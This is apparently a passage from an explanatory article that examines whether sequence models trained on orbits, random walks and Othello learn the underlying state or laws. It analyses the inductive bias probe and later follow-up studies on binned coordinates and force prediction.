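This model treats RS as if it ended at position 3. The answers for R and RS agree in two of the four tasks, and the answers for RR and RRS agree in all four, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. Four pairs of walks end at different positions. R agrees with RR and with RRS in two tasks each, and RS agrees with both in all four. The answers therefore differ in 4 of 16 comparisons, so D-IB is 0.25.

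A model that tracked the position perfectly would get an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because random tasks give both positions the same answer half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither score means much alone, because a model that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB, and one that guessed at random would match the perfect model's D-IB.

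### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues take their main example from the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of motion and gravity, which also applied to many other problems. The researchers asked whether a network that can predict orbits has made the same step from prediction to general laws.

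They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the coordinates of a star and its planets at regular intervals, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

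In Newton's mechanics, the state of such a system consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The researchers invented 100 tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the model on 1 percent of the true forces on the planets in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, the model had to predict only the size of the force, and the researchers then used *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force *F* is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program produced a different nonsensical formula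 for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

Vafa and colleagues read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the model extrapolates as if it had a separate law for each sample. All five formulas came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, so they describe a single function. They show that no short formula fits that function, and a search for formulas in inaccurate predictions would likely give a different result each time.

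As a check on the method, the researchers predicted each force from the two examples with the most similar true states. The program then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. But the comparison favoured this simple method because it received the masses. The transformer couldn't work out a light planet's mass from positions, since that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave the model two known forces from every test system. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal those masses, and it did no better. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, so the masses no longer mattered. Missing information therefore can't explain the whole failure.

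A smaller experiment tested three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that those ten numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other 440 times were poor. Such models can all state Newton's law when asked, so this looks like a failure to recognise where a known law applies.

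### Scores for walks and boards

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to walks on a line with five positions and to Othello, using five kinds of network. After training, all the networks chose legal moves at least 99 percent of the time. To see what this training contributed, the researchers repeated the probe with untrained networks, whose fine-tuning started from random weights. Each cell gives R-IB, then D-IB.

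| Network | Walks, untrained | Walks, trained | Othello, untrained | Othello, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

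Learning to predict walks raised R-IB for every network, but the scores were still far from perfect, even with only five positions to track. The transformer did worst. In Othello, its R-IB was no higher after training on 20 million games than before, and its D-IB was lower. By this measure, learning the game did not make the transformer more likely to use the board in a new task.

The high D-IB of some untrained networks does not indicate knowledge. In Othello, the untrained RNN had a D-IB of 0.99 but an R-IB of only 0.23, as would be expected if its answers to different inputs were almost unrelated.

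The Othello scores also depend on the details of the test. With 10 fine-tuning examples instead of 100, the trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36, compared with 0.58 and 0.85 with 500 examples. The inputs came from only 210 ten-move openings, which all used the same moves in different orders so that a network couldn't do well just by noticing which squares were occupied.

D-IB has a deeper problem with a game like Othello. The invented tasks give every board a random answer, so the ideal learner treats two boards that differ by a single disc as unrelated. A network that represented the board square by square would probably give such boards similar answers, and D-IB would penalize the network for this.

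The researchers also fine-tuned the networks on three more natural tasks, but here the transformer clearly benefited from having learned to predict moves. Its accuracy rose from 75.4 to 95.6 percent in judging which colour had more discs, from 85.5 to 96.5 percent in judging whether black had more of its discs in the top or the bottom half, and from 96.7 to 99.6 percent in judging whether black had more discs along the edge. The transformer had evidently learned something about the board that was useful for other tasks, although R-IB and D-IB showed no improvement.

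Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on the probe also did better on these three tasks. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and give its correlations with accuracy, without a sign, as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes but with a minus sign, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. The untrained RNN's very high D-IB accounts for much of this negative correlation, but the correlations are also negative among the five trained networks. The ratio therefore doesn't show which networks have more reusable knowledge of Othello.

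### Boards with the same legal moves

If a network doesn't treat each board as a separate state, it may group boards together. Vafa and colleagues propose that networks group boards by their legal next moves, which are enough to predict a legal move. Two boards can differ in many squares and still allow exactly the same moves.

To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with different legal moves and pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 on the first kind and 0.46 on the second, and Mamba scored 0.73 and 0.49. The gap appeared in all five networks, and also in the walks, where the three middle positions all allow the same steps. The networks were therefore more likely to confuse two states if the same moves were legal in both.

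In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board. It got many boards wrong, but the boards it produced often had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. It seemed to recover just enough of the board to find the legal moves.

This would be a clear case of task-bound knowledge, in which a model keeps the distinctions that its training task rewards and loses the rest. But the networks still distinguished many boards with the same legal moves. Two boards that allow the same moves also probably have more discs in common than two that don't, so a network that gave similar answers for similar boards would show the same gap even if legal moves played no special role. One could separate these explanations by comparing pairs of boards that differ in the same number of squares.

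Othello-GPT also retains much more than the legal moves, since a probe can read nearly every square from its hidden states. These findings are compatible because the probe learns where each square is represented from a very large number of positions, while fine-tuning has to find a useful representation from only 100 examples. The network can therefore represent the board, and even use it to choose moves, but still draw on other features first when it is fine-tuned on a new task.

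### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accepted that the orbit model had not learned Newton's mechanics and traced the failure to three choices in the model's setup.

One was the rounding of coordinates into 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear probe could read each bin's coordinate from its vector in the trained orbit model, and the R² was only about 0.86. When they mapped a circular orbit through these vectors, it broke up into four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which a network can hardly calculate without accurate positions.

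In a simpler experiment with waves, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins, *V*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

With twice as many bins, a network would need about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

This makes the bins a likely obstacle but doesn't prove that they caused the failure. The vectors are only the network's input, and later layers may represent position better. Those layers must at least preserve small differences in position in some form, since the model predicts orbits almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could also exist in a nonlinear form that their probe would miss.

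A model doesn't have to learn a map of the bins if it receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. With continuous coordinates, small errors build up as the model predicts from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the model to handle imperfect input. Continuous coordinates with the right amount of noise gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried. Bins could still give better predictions when there was a lot of data and no noise was added, which may be why the original study chose them.

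Even these improved models did not come to represent orbits in Newton's terms. What they represented depended on how many earlier positions they could use:

| Positions available | Probe for the shape of the ellipse | Probe for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | R² about 0.998 | R² about 0.9 |
| 2 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the model seems to work like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the whole history and continuing along it. With two, it has to work more like Newton. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

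**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + Δ*t*² **a**(*t*),

where **a** is the acceleration that gravity produces at the current position. The two positions supply the first two terms, and the model has to calculate the third. The ellipse-fitting models made the more accurate predictions, because a long history makes them less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's.

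The orbits in this experiment were simpler than the original ones because every planet circled a star of the same mass. In the original data, the stars ranged from half the sun's mass to five times as much. The star's mass can't be worked out from two positions, so a model limited to two positions could not have predicted the original orbits accurately. Fixing the mass also makes the force depend only on position, so the probe found a function of position, which is weaker than a law relating force to mass.

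Liu and colleagues also did not test whether their models could use these forces in a new task. The original study had fine-tuned its models on invented tasks, but Liu and colleagues used linear probes to read the forces instead. The model with two positions may well learn about forces from a few examples, but their results don't show that it does.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did test this kind of transfer, with models of about the original size that kept the 7,000 bins. They fine-tuned each model on 25 known forces per orbit and tested it on 424 others. They scored the predicted directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. A model trained only to predict the next position averaged 0.337. Another model predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and also learned during training to predict how its own hidden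 state would change as the planet moved. It averaged 0.544. Part of the original failure therefore depends on how a model learns to predict, and the bins don't rule out improvement. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

The most accurate forecaster was a third design, which built comparisons between the bodies into the network. Its forecasting error was less than half that of the model that scored 0.544, but here too the better forecaster scored lower on the direction of the force.

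These low scores have little to do with gravity, because finding the direction of the force takes one subtraction and no knowledge of Newton's law. The force on a planet points straight at its star, and both positions are in the input. A model that forecasts an orbit well but gets this direction wrong is failing at a very simple new use of positions it already handles.

The central claim of Vafa and colleagues still holds, since accurate prediction did not give any of the ordinary models an understanding of orbits in terms of forces. The claim that such models have only piecemeal rules is weaker, because an ellipse is a coherent description of an orbit. The ellipse and the time a planet takes to go round it together determine the planet's acceleration at every point, so a model that represents the ellipse has most of what it would need to calculate forces. This does not establish whether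 fine-tuning would make use of the ellipse.

### What fine-tuning measures

One objection to the inductive bias probe is that fine-tuning changes the model, so the result depends on how the model learns as well as on what it already represents. A network could represent the board perfectly and still learn a new task from some other feature of its hidden states, if that feature fit the 100 examples.

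Vafa and colleagues reply that they intend to measure how a model learns. People use pretrained models as a starting point for new tasks, so a representation that plays no part in learning those tasks is of little use to them.

This is a fair answer, and it suits the question of whether knowledge is reusable. But it means a low score shows only that this kind of fine-tuning did not use the true state. The model may still represent that state, and another kind of training might let the model use it, much as limiting training to one layer helped Gemma use what it had learned about a hidden city.

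The transformer's Othello scores were similar after 50 and 500 steps of fine-tuning. A more informative experiment would freeze the trained network and fit only a new output layer to the same invented tasks. If the frozen network then gave the same answer for different move sequences that led to the same board, while the fully fine-tuned network did not, it would mean that the board was already available in the trained network and full fine-tuning did not use it.
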